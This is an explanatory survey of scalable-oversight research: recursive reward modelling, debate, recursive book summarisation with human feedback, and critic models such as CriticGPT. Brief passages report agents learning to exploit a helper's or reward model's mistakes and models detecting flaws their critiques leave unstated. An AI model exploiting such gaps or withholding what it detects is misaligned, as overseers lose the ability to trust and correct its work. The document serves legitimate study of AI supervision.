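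Leike and colleagues suggest applying the method to the breakdown too. One agent proposes a list of things to check, another points out what is missing, and a person judges the result. Recognising that an item belongs on the list should be easier than thinking of it, but someone still has to think of it, and an agent trained on human judgements may overlook the same things people do. They also suggest judging breakdowns by real-world outcomes. That could work for novels, which readers will eventually review, but not for mistakes that must never happen, because the outcome is known only after the mistake has been made.

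Leike did not expect agents to propose breakdowns any time soon. In the 2019 interview, he imagined human experts writing them by hand, perhaps three to five levels deep, and thought this would be enough for many tasks. Beyond some point, people would no longer know how to divide up the evaluation.

### Whether errors grow from level to level

Helpers will make mistakes that sometimes lead the people relying on them to make wrong judgements, and those judgements train the next helper. Leike and colleagues left open whether the errors would accumulate or die out.

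A simple formula illustrates the two possibilities. It is not part of the proposal. Let e(k) be the share of judgements that are wrong at level k:

e(k) = a × e(k − 1) + b

Here b is the share of new mistakes at each level, and a measures how strongly mistakes carry over from the level below. Suppose b is 0.02 and there is no initial error.

| Level | Error if a = 0.5 | Error if a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
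| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.149 |

When a is below 1, the error settles at b / (1 − a) as the designer adds levels. This limit is 0.04 if a is 0.5, but 0.2, or one wrong judgement in five, if a is 0.9. If a is 1.2, the error reaches about 0.15 after five levels and passes 0.5 at the tenth.

If people catch half of a helper's mistakes, and each one they miss spoils one judgement, a is 0.5. It rises above 1 if each mistake spoils more than one judgement on average. Reinforcement learning makes this quite possible, because an agent can learn to exploit a helper's mistakes, as some of the Atari agents exploited those of frozen reward models. A helper might wrongly approve only one chip design in a hundred, but the chip-designing agent could learn to produce mostly designs that the helper wrongly approves.

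Leike and colleagues hoped to limit errors by using several helpers together, or by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. They suggested that if errors stay within bounds, one could argue by mathematical induction that every agent in the chain does what its user intends. The first step is to show that the first agent does so, and the second is to show that each such agent helps to train another like it. The second step is difficult because it has to hold at every level, including those where people understand least of what they are judging.

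Using several helpers protects against error only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five helpers each give the wrong answer 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in less than 1% of cases. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, the same as a single helper.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that neither recursive reward modelling nor debate has a good way of combining evidence whose errors are correlated, which they consider a serious gap. They are concerned with AI systems that do safety research. Such systems often share training data, training methods and even the same weights, so their errors are likely to be correlated. A person might then receive many reports that are each reasonable, given their stated uncertainty,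 and still draw far too confident a conclusion from them.

In 2019 Leike said that recursive reward modelling was only an idea and that his team had done little work on how errors accumulate. A good test needed a task that was too hard for people to judge alone but easy enough for the agents of the time, and few tasks met both conditions. One option was to train a chess agent using the judgements of an amateur who finds it hard to recognise checkmate. A helper would make checkmate much easier to see by colouring the squares under threat. Leike thought this would show how well training works when labels are occasionally wrong, but that simpler experiments could show the same. Experiments with more than one level of assistance came later.

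### Iterated amplification and debate

The idea of using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems predates the proposal by Leike and colleagues. In the discussion of Vika's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether their proposal was just a special case of Christiano's work, since Christiano had already described applying reward modelling recursively. Leike replied that he was "not entirely sure".

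Christiano's framework, called iterated amplification, alternates between two steps. Amplification makes an agent more capable, typically by splitting a task into pieces and using a copy of the agent on each piece. Distillation trains a single, faster agent to do what the amplified system does. The new agent then goes through amplification. Christiano hoped that if the first agent did what people wanted, and neither step changed that, later agents would too.

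Most people have a narrower version in mind, in which the agent learns by imitating how an expert reasons. Leike and colleagues use the example of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage, then combine the answers. The agent learns to split up questions and combine the answers in the same way.

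Recursive reward modelling splits up only the evaluation. An agent can reach its pineapple estimate by any method, and people then judge the estimate with help. One participant in the discussion had assumed that recursive reward modelling would work out 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 by first adding 1 + 2 and 3 + 4, but Leike explained that imitating an expert works that way.

Leike and colleagues expected that imitating an expert would produce systems that are easier to understand and trust, because they reason in steps that a person has shown them. An agent that learns from judgements can find methods that no expert would have thought of, so it has an advantage in performance if judging is easier than doing. But people may understand very little of how it works.

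Christiano said that recursive reward modelling fits his framework in the broad sense, though he believed that Leike's team had arrived at it mostly independently. Leike later explained that in recursive reward modelling, amplification is the help that people get from an assistant, and distillation is RLHF.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed earlier in 2018, two agents argue about a question in front of a person, who picks the one that made the most true and useful statements. One agent's win is the other's loss. The method depends on the truth being easier to argue for than a lie. Leike and colleagues doubted whether people could judge well if the agents were much more persuasive than the people judging them.

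The planner and critic in Leike's example resemble the two sides of a debate. Leike said recursive reward modelling differs from debate in that it involves people more closely, doesn't require their judgements to produce a winner and a loser, and lets the agents do things other than write text. Christiano did not think debate fitted his framework on its face, but he and Irving believed debate and iterated amplification would probably either both work or both fail. If so, we should learn a good deal from evidence about one of these methods about the others.

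In 2019 Leike also saw a difference in what the research groups were trying to build. OpenAI and Ought, a research organisation, mostly studied systems that answer questions, whereas his team at DeepMind wanted to train agents that act in the world. He later moved to OpenAI, where he worked on language models.

### When the judge is outside familiar territory

Wei Dai raised a more fundamental objection in the same discussion. Recursive reward modelling takes human judgement as its standard, but people judge reliably only in a limited range of situations. A very capable agent pursuing reward could change its user's surroundings so quickly and extensively that the user might have to judge situations no one has ever faced. The user's judgement may then fail, just as a reward model fails on unfamiliar inputs.

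Leike agreed that the problem was important. A person supervising an agent needs to notice when their judgement has become unreliable, and then ask for more help or hand over to another procedure. But he considered the problem outside the scope of the proposal, which focused on aligning one agent with one user because his team thought that was the hardest technical part.

Wei Dai did not accept that the problem could be set aside in this way. He asked readers to imagine that the user is an AI system whose goals make sense only in a narrow range of situations. Outside that range, it has no opinion or extrapolates at random. Suppose a second agent pursues those goals so effectively that it ends up outside that range. On a simple definition, the second agent is still aligned because it is doing what its user's goals call for, but many people would find that unacceptable. Wei Dai concluded that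 without an account of how people's judgement fails, it is hard even to say what aligning an agent with one person means.

He did see a reasonable case for starting by assuming that users have sound judgement, since this might produce tools for the harder problem. But he wrote that researchers who do so should be clear about what would remain unsolved, or alignment will look easier than it is.

The objection is especially strong against the recursive version of the method, because people add levels so that it can handle work they don't understand well. Evaluation assistance can make such work easier to understand, but it can't supply an opinion that the person doesn't have. Leike himself gave an example in 2019. Helpers could check whether a book on moral philosophy was novel and interesting, but real progress in the subject might require readers to change their values, and he did not know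 how anyone would judge whether they had changed in the right direction.

### Leike's case in 2022

Leike returned to the subject in 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, most fully in the post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. One of its main arguments is that judging is easier than doing. Leike gives many examples, such as spectators who can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play at that level, and shoppers who can compare smartphones they could not build.

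His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it typically takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That agreement rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

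Leike also gave examples where judging something is harder than producing it. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't check the ingredients without a laboratory, so poor products often flood the market. Deliberately hidden flaws are harder to find than honest mistakes. If people suspect that a program is malicious, they can't safely run it to see what it does, and rewriting it from scratch might take less work than finding the flaw.

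Leike took seriously a case in which a model predicts biological processes extremely well but can't explain how. It might design a drug that people couldn't judge safe without human trials, even with equally capable helpers, and trials might miss side effects that take many years to appear. His answer to such problems was to reject any work for which the model can't provide evidence, even though some of it will be good. This lowers performance, a loss he called an alignment tax. Rejecting unsupported work protects people only from claims they recognise as unsupported, so they still rely on helpers to find the gaps.

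Leike's aim had also become more modest. The goal in 2018 was a method that would keep working for agents with superhuman ability in many fields. In 2022 he wrote that recursive reward modelling "won't scale indefinitely" and does not need to, because it only has to work long enough to supervise AI systems that do alignment research, and those systems could then find better methods. Christiano took a similar view in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he called debate and recursive reward modelling plausible approaches for "mildly superhuman systems". Leike had also become more optimistic because of early results with critic models that helped people find flaws.

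The argument now depends on whether people can judge alignment research. Leike thought they could, since otherwise a human researcher who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone else. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of this research involves questions that people systematically misjudge, such as what a test on a small model implies about a more powerful one. Training an AI on human approval would then leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. In other sciences, later experiments often expose such errors, but in alignment research they might go unnoticed until a dangerous system is released.

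By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic about alignment overall than he had ever been. But he reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team had made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria for success, despite spending much of 2025 on them. The team did not know why, but its best guess was that reasoning doesn't help with the tasks of this kind for which it had reliable answers, so its methods could add little.

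## Summaries of whole books judged by people who had not read them

Leike and colleagues had imagined assistants that summarise novels for the people judging the novels. In 2021 Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, a team at OpenAI managed by Leike and Christiano, tried something close to this with real books. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained GPT-3 to summarise entire novels, although the model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Most of the people who gave feedback had not read the novels.

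### From 100,000 words to one paragraph

A program cuts the book into passages of similar length, where possible at paragraph or chapter breaks. The model summarises each passage. The program then joins about ten of these summaries, and the model summarises the result. This continues until a single summary covers the whole book. A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also receives as many of the summaries just before it as will fit.

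Wu and colleagues aimed to cut the text to between a fifth and a tenth of its length at each level, though usually by less at the top. The table follows a 100,000-word novel, cut to about a seventh of its length at each of the first three levels and to half at the last. The 200 passages and 20 second-level summaries are the averages for the books in the experiment.

| Level | Number of summaries | Input for each | Length of each | Total length |
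|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500 words of the novel | 70 words | 14,000 words |
| 2 | 20 | 10 summaries, 700 words | 100 words | 2,000 words |
| 3 | 3 | about 7 summaries, 700 words | 100 words | 300 words |
| 4 | 1 | 3 summaries, 300 words | 150 words | 150 words |

Shorter works need fewer levels. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, a newsletter item, gives the word counts for *Romeo and Juliet*. The play's 25,433 words became 72 summaries totalling 5,809 words, then 7 totalling 692 words, and finally one of 116 words.

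### What the raters were judging

At the first level, a rater read a passage of the novel and compared two summaries of it. At the second, the rater read ten summaries in place of 5,000 words of the novel. At the top level, 300 words replaced the entire book. Raters judged the summaries on accuracy, coherence and coverage of what mattered. At higher levels, they could also credit a summary for describing the larger story instead of listing events.

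Wu and colleagues trained their model with the method that *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, had used for short texts. The model first learned to imitate human-written summaries and was then trained with reward modelling. Training began with the lowest-level summaries, because raters can't usefully judge a summary of unreadable summaries.

Wu and colleagues say this counts as recursive reward modelling if the lower summaries are meant to help people judge the higher ones. On that view, a rater at the second level is judging a summary of 5,000 words of the novel, and the ten summaries are evaluation assistance. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes the project this way.

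The raters had to judge each summary only against the text that the model had received. If a first-level summary names the wrong murderer, a second-level summary that repeats the name is accurate by this standard, and the reward model learns to favour it. The top-level reward therefore reflects how well the model summarises three short summaries, rather than how well it summarises the book.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let raters consult the novel when the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They chose the simpler version because GPT-3 could process so little text at once, and because consulting the novel would have complicated the software and the raters' work.

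Unlike the 2018 proposal, the experiment splits up the writing as well as the judging. The model writes the final summary without access to the novel, so it lacks the same information as the rater.

### Thirteen hours or fifteen minutes

The reason to use the tree is that it saves raters' time. Raters took over 12 hours on average to read a full book, and more than another hour to summarise it. A single task in the tree generally took them 10 to 15 minutes, so each piece of feedback on a whole book would have taken over 50 times as long. Wu and colleagues estimate that in the time spent on 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, raters could have summarised at most 2,000 full books.

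The researchers also measured how long the two kinds of feedback took. For a first-level passage, a rater needed about 2.5 minutes to read the text, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two existing summaries, so one demonstration took 6.5 minutes and one comparison took 4. Because most of the comparison time went on reading, raters usually made three comparisons per passage, among three summaries. By these estimates each comparison should have taken 2.3 minutes, but in practice it took 1.8, less than a third of the time for a demonstration.

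The saving comes with a small loss of information. Three summaries can be ranked in only six ways, so three comparisons among them provide at most 2.6 bits instead of 3.

Comparisons were nevertheless at least as useful for training as written summaries. Wu and colleagues tested this on first-level passages with a smaller, six-billion-parameter model. Training on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data, the mixture was clearly better than demonstrations alone, as imitation had begun to bring diminishing returns while comparisons still improved the model.

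### Forty books from 2020

To evaluate the summaries, Wu and colleagues assigned two raters to read each of the 40 most popular books published in 2020, according to the website Goodreads. Each rater wrote a summary, then scored the other rater's summary and several models' summaries on a scale of 1 to 7. The two raters agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

The books had to be new because GPT-3 had already learned about many older ones in training. When the researchers gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, its summary still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort", a name that no longer appeared in the text.

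Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human summary, and over 15% scored 5. The model's average score was still far below that of the human summaries. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on imitation for the 175-billion-parameter model and helped the smaller one less. Non-fiction was easier. All six non-fiction books were among the eleven whose model summaries scored highest.

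The most common complaint was that the model confused the characters. In the novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost, while her friend Mo survives. In one summary, which scored 2, Mo dies in the crash in the first paragraph but goes to a wedding in the third, and Finn's brother belongs to another family. Other summaries left out the main point. One of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president.

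### Errors on the way up

Leike and colleagues had left open whether errors would accumulate from level to level, and in this experiment they did. Summaries of full books scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to each level carrying over mistakes from the one before.

Part of the drop in scores, however, may come from errors that were present all along but that people scoring a single step had no way to notice. They compared the step with its input, while those who scored the final summary had read the book and could see everything it had missed. The drop therefore doesn't cleanly measure how fast errors grow.

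Summarising in a tree at least limits how many times each passage is rewritten. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis*, a 2026 paper on combining retrieved texts, points out that each merge may add a falsehood or lose information. In the 100,000-word example, the model rewrites the opening passage four times. If it had instead merged the 200 passages one after another into a running summary, it might have rewritten the opening 199 times.

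More feedback on the upper levels didn't solve the problem. A version of the model trained only on the first part of the tree (the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that combines them) did about as well on whole books as versions trained on the full tree. Training can therefore be cheaper, because judgements on roughly the first 6,000 words of a book were enough. But judgements at the levels where raters depended most on the model's own summaries brought no measurable benefit, which is less encouraging for the recursive idea.

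The final model trained on the full tree was even noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain this and did not rule out a bug or bad luck, but they suggest several reasons why training at higher levels is hard:

- The quality of the input falls towards the top, and raters agreed with each other less often when the summaries they were given were less coherent.
- The model trains on summaries written by an earlier version but in use has to work from its own, which may contain different mistakes.
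- Only about a third of the training tasks in the full-tree runs came from the lowest level, which accounts for most of the tree and may matter most to the result.

Further training at the first level generally improved the ratings at the second. Reducing the errors entering an upper level was often the most effective way to raise its quality.

### Tasks that resist cutting

Some failures would remain even if every step were done well. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The surrounding chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the passage alone does not, and the model summarized it as a marriage proposal. A careful rater who saw only that passage might have approved the summary.

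Wu and colleagues describe two further cases. In a mystery, a detail in chapter 2 may matter only because of what happens in chapter 30, and a summariser who hasn't read that far has no reason to keep it. Resentment between two characters may build up through dozens of small remarks, each too minor to include in a summary of its chapter, although together they form a major theme of the book. Both can be lost at the first level even if everyone follows the rules of the task. Training can't correct this, because the reward for a passage summary depends only on that summary and not on the quality of the final one.

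The same difficulty appears in much simpler tasks. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of finding the second smallest number in a long list. In the list 3, 9, 14, 5, 6, 20, the answer is 5. But if the list is cut in half, the second smallest numbers in the two halves are 9 and 6, and no method of combining those can recover the 5. Keeping the two smallest numbers from each half instead gives 3, 9, 5 and 6, and the second smallest of these is 5.

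Xu and colleagues separate three ways in which a divided task can lose quality:

share of the ideal score kept = share kept after splitting × share kept after merging × share kept after processing the parts

If each of three stages keeps 90% of the information, the result keeps 73%. Better models can process and merge the parts better, but they can't recover information lost in the split. In tests on texts of 128,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words, splitting generally helped with summarizing, answering questions and finding numbers. It hurt performance on identifying characters from dialogue, where the clues are spread across the whole text.

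The problem with the list of numbers can be fixed because the final question is known in advance, so the instructions for each part can ask for whatever the next level will need. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small test with 100 questions about books and films. Ordinary summaries contained the correct answer to 10 of them, while the model answered 29 correctly when it was given the question at every step of the tree. For a general summary, nobody can tell the model beforehand which details will matter.

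This suggests a rough test for whether a task can be divided into separately judged parts. A person should be able to say what each part must pass on without having seen the others. Counting the spelling errors in a novel passes this test, but checking whether its plot makes sense does not, because two chapters may each make sense on their own and still contradict each other.

One remedy is to let the higher level ask questions of the lower one. A rater who sees a marriage proposal in a summary could ask what the man said just before it. Wu and colleagues thought going back to the source would be especially useful with a model that could answer questions about it. They left open whether a model could learn to choose the divisions itself instead of following a fixed program.

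### Models that read the whole book

There are still reasons to divide the work, even though many later models can take in an entire novel at once and no longer need the tree for its original purpose. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested GPT-5 on a task that required it to consider nearly every pair of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100, although the text was well within the 272,000 tokens it could accept.

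The researchers then stored the text outside the model and let GPT-5 write programs to inspect it, divide it and send pieces to a smaller model. With up to three levels of such calls, the score rose to 76. The model chose the divisions to suit the task, as Wu and colleagues had hoped one might. On questions about computer code, though, three levels scored 58, lower than the 66 scored with two. Nobody judged the intermediate pieces, so these results are evidence about dividing work but not about supervising it.

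The benefit of reading a whole book at once also depends on how well the model uses what it reads. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models 16 recent novels and asked for summaries that answered particular questions. Six models from 2024 mentioned 76 to 95% of the relevant main themes but only 11 to 38% of the fine details. They missed more details from the middle of a book than from its beginning or end.

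Accuracy was also poor. On average across the six models, 55 to 58% of the sentences were faithful to the novel, depending on the type of question. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 47 to 56%. The same model scored 79 to 87% on Wikipedia texts of up to 8,000 tokens in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025). The texts and tasks differ, so length may not explain the whole gap. Newer models probably do better.

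Summarising a book in a tree can also work better when the model sees some of the original text. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, gave a model selected sentences from the book along with the summaries it had to merge. In a check of one novel, 73% of the claims in the resulting summary were correct, compared with 59% for an ordinary tree and 60% for a model that read the book directly. These percentages are consistent with as few as 22 claims in each of the two tree summaries, in which case the improvement would be three claims. When the researchers replaced the lower summaries entirely with extracts, accuracy fell to 49%.

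### Checking a summary against a novel

A person who has not read a book can judge whether a summary of it is coherent but not, as *FABLES* (2024) points out, whether it is faithful. Ou and Lapata cite a cost of $200 to $250 per book for checking faithfulness, which covers about ten hours of work after the reader has finished the novel. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions doubts about whether human evaluations of long summaries can be reproduced, and conflicting findings on whether models can replace those evaluations.

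Deng and colleagues found that when GPT-4o checked statements against a full novel, it matched the verdicts of three experts only 53% of the time, little better than chance. When it saw only the relevant section of about 4,000 tokens, it matched them 92% of the time. The same short sections were not enough for crowd workers, who matched the experts only 68% of the time.

Newer judges can do much better with whole books. *LongNovel* (2026) tested how well models could tell faithful summaries from ones containing false statements. Guessing would be right half the time. With texts of 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v4-flash was right 83% of the time, GPT-5.2-chat 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%. Each figure is based on 100 summaries and could be off by eight or nine percentage points. A majority vote of these three models did no better than DeepSeek-v4-flash alone.

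Dividing the work did not reliably improve results in this test. The researchers cut each summary into small pieces, matched each piece with a section of the novel, and accepted the summary only if every piece passed. GPT-5.2-chat gained a point or two, but an older model, DeepSeek-v3, fell from 67% to 50% at the greatest length. Requiring every piece to pass makes the method very sensitive to small errors. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of accurate pieces, and its errors are independent, an accurate 20-piece summary has a 36% chance of passing. At an error rate of 1%, the chance is 82%.

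Deng and colleagues also had an advantage over raters of ordinary summaries. They wrote each question about a known section of the novel, so they could give the judge the right 4,000 tokens. With an ordinary summary, someone first has to find the passage that would show a statement to be false.

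## Critics and code reviewers that help people find flaws

To show that a summary is wrong, someone has to find the passage that contradicts it. A critic can do that search so that the person only has to check what it reports, as with the narrow lifts in the hospital plan. Real critics miss some flaws and report others that don't exist, so they help only if people can tell the good objections from the bad ones.

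### Critiques of short summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise one aspect of a short text and to criticise such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). One text describes a quiet king who does every job himself instead of giving orders, and ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". A summary of its setting mentioned only a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting is a video game. The models learned by imitating critiques that people had written, without reinforcement learning.

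The researchers then asked raters to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some raters worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. Assisted raters listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They were also stricter, criticising 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted raters, and giving an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

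A longer list might only mean that raters had accepted bad criticisms. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Assisted raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those working alone. The people who wrote the summaries also judged the raters' other criticisms, and considered 71% valid when raters had assistance and 73% when they did not. The critic therefore helped raters find more real flaws with almost no loss of accuracy, although assisted raters still missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

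Most of the additional flaws were minor, and omissions were the largest group. The task was fairly easy, since a rater could do it without help in about ten minutes. The experiment is good evidence that a critic can make people more thorough at work they can already judge, but much weaker evidence that it can help with work they can't judge.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic may fail to detect a flaw, or it may detect that something is wrong without producing a criticism that a person could check. The second failure matters more for safety, because the model contains the information needed to correct the output but the rater never receives it.

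Saunders and colleagues looked for such failures by comparing two ways of choosing between two answers from the same model. In the first, the model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the answer with the lower estimate wins. In the second, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how serious each criticism is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins. If the first method picks better answers, the model detects differences in quality that its critiques don't convey.

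For summaries, using the model's own estimates to pick answers worked better than using critiques, and the gap showed no sign of shrinking with larger models. The estimates also worked better on a logic puzzle in which the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfied a list of conditions. But critiques worked better for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions. This may be partly because a person checks each critique, so a wrong one does little harm.

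A gap doesn't prove that the model has found a specific flaw and not reported it. For instance, the model might recognise a careless rater's writing style and correctly predict that the summary is poor without having found anything wrong with it.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect this trend to continue, and did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning.

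### Measuring help when people don't know the answer

Raters decided which criticisms of the summaries were valid, and they could be wrong. This is a general difficulty in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems well on tasks that people find hard or costly to judge. Researchers can't tell whether the assistance worked if nobody involved can judge the task.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this in her 2021 post on aligning narrowly superhuman models. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, and experts check the result only at the end. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

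*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version run at Anthropic. It used multiple-choice tests, so the existing answer keys could stand in for the experts. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model but not retrain it. One test consisted of specialised exam questions. The other asked about stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and gave participants five minutes per question.

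| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or people with unlimited time | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. Participants found ways to check the model without knowing the subject. For exam questions, some restarted the conversation for each option, asked whether it was true or false, and looked for inconsistencies. For stories, they asked the model for a quotation and searched for it in the text.

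They also became overconfident. On exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%. When the combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Some participants accepted plausible but false statements from the model because they knew too little to question them.

The experiment was small, with five participants in each test. The researchers excluded one person from each test for doing better alone than the best model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could see which of their strategies worked. People supervising a more capable system could not count on getting that feedback.

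The design is still used. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, non-experts guide a stronger model in writing software requirements, and an expert who took no part evaluates the result.

### Planting bugs to train CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to computer code and from imitation to reinforcement learning. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They trained it mainly on programs that ChatGPT had written in response to requests from ChatGPT's training data.

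1. A contractor edits one of the programs to plant a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
3. The contractor compares four critiques of the program, three by models and one made from the description in step 2. The ratings cover several features, such as whether a critique mentions the planted bug or invents a problem, as well as overall quality.
4. The researchers fit a reward model to the ratings of overall quality.
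5. The critic trains by reinforcement learning to score well with the reward model.

In one example, a function is supposed to create a list of n separate empty lists. The contractor changes the Python expression `[[] for _ in range(n)]` to `[[]] * n`, which looks like a shorter way to write the same thing. But the new version repeats the same list n times, so adding an item to the first list adds it to all the others.

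To keep the bugs difficult, contractors were supposed to test each one on a critic and submit it only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

Planting bugs in programs makes critiques much easier to judge. A contractor who doesn't know what is wrong with a program can't tell whether a critique has missed the bug, and may choose the critique that reads best. Contractors agreed more often on which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on programs without planted bugs did much worse.

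However, planted bugs differ from the ones a model makes. They were more severe and harder for people to find, and the critic learned to ignore some kinds of error that were rare among them. McAleese and colleagues therefore also tested the critic on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a rater had already caught. These have the opposite bias, since they leave out every bug the raters missed.

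Critiques that list more problems are more likely to include the real bug, but they also contain more false or trivial complaints. To control this balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of:

reward + bonus × number of problems listed

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, so the designer can change the balance without retraining the critic.

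In one published example, CriticGPT reviewed a program that was meant to open files only in a folder called `/safedir`. The program checked whether the file's path began with that text. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass, which is a real security flaw. But it also criticised the program for only reading files and not writing to them, although nobody had asked for a program that could write files.

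### People, critics and teams

For comparison, contractors wrote their own critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took about 50 minutes per program. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to the contractor's in 63% of cases for natural bugs and more than 80% for planted ones.

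McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews. The contractors also didn't know some of the software libraries, and some of the planted bugs were very hard to find. The researchers were sure that better human reviewers existed, but these contractors were typical of the people whose feedback trained ChatGPT.

Contractors also worked in teams with CriticGPT, using its critique as a draft. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often rewrote them or added their own. Teams wrote much more complete critiques than people alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. People alone invented the fewest bugs, CriticGPT invented considerably more, and teams came in between. For a given level of completeness, teams included fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT did at any setting of the bonus.

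In these teams, the critic found most of the problems and the person removed some of the false complaints, which is roughly the division of work that Leike and colleagues had hoped for. Contractors preferred a team's critique to an unassisted person's in 60% of cases, but they preferred CriticGPT's critique to an unassisted person's at least as often, so the comparison didn't show any benefit from removing false complaints.

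The critic was also useful outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which involved no code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

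Part of that difference arises because the 24% covers only answers the critic objected to. This selection is useful because it directs people to answers worth checking again. But in the other 76% of cases, someone had to read an objection that was wrong or made little difference to the rating.

### A harder test with known answers

Most of these results show that critiques were more complete or that contractors liked them better. McAleese and colleagues tested directly whether critiques make people's judgements more accurate. They gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed a set of automatic tests and one that failed them. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code.

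Critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspected that the critic had too little computing time compared with the model that wrote the solutions. They had to sample many solutions from the model to find problems that contractors struggled with, but the critic had only one attempt at each. They also used an early version of the critic, without the search through 28 candidates. Despite these limitations, the negative result matters because this test was the closest to the purpose of evaluation assistance.

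A complete test would have required training two versions of ChatGPT, one on ordinary feedback and one on feedback from assisted raters, and comparing their code. This was too expensive, so McAleese and colleagues had to assume that catching more bugs leads to better training. They noted that a critic might instead add its own consistent errors to the feedback. In the 2018 proposal's terms, they had trained the first agent, the critic, but not the second, which would learn from the assisted feedback. Later experiments added further levels, including critiques of critiques.

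### Rewarding a critic for the corrections it leads to

CriticGPT learned from contractors' opinions of its critiques. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead had a second model revise its answer after reading the critique, and rewarded the critic when the revision was correct. They used mathematics problems with known answers.

Rewarding the critic simply for a correct final answer made it too cautious. It seldom spoiled a correct answer, but it left too many wrong ones uncorrected. The second reward was 1 when a wrong answer became right and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. This made the critic too aggressive, so it corrected more errors but also caused the other model to abandon more correct answers. Neither reward trained the critic to judge reliably whether the original answer was right.

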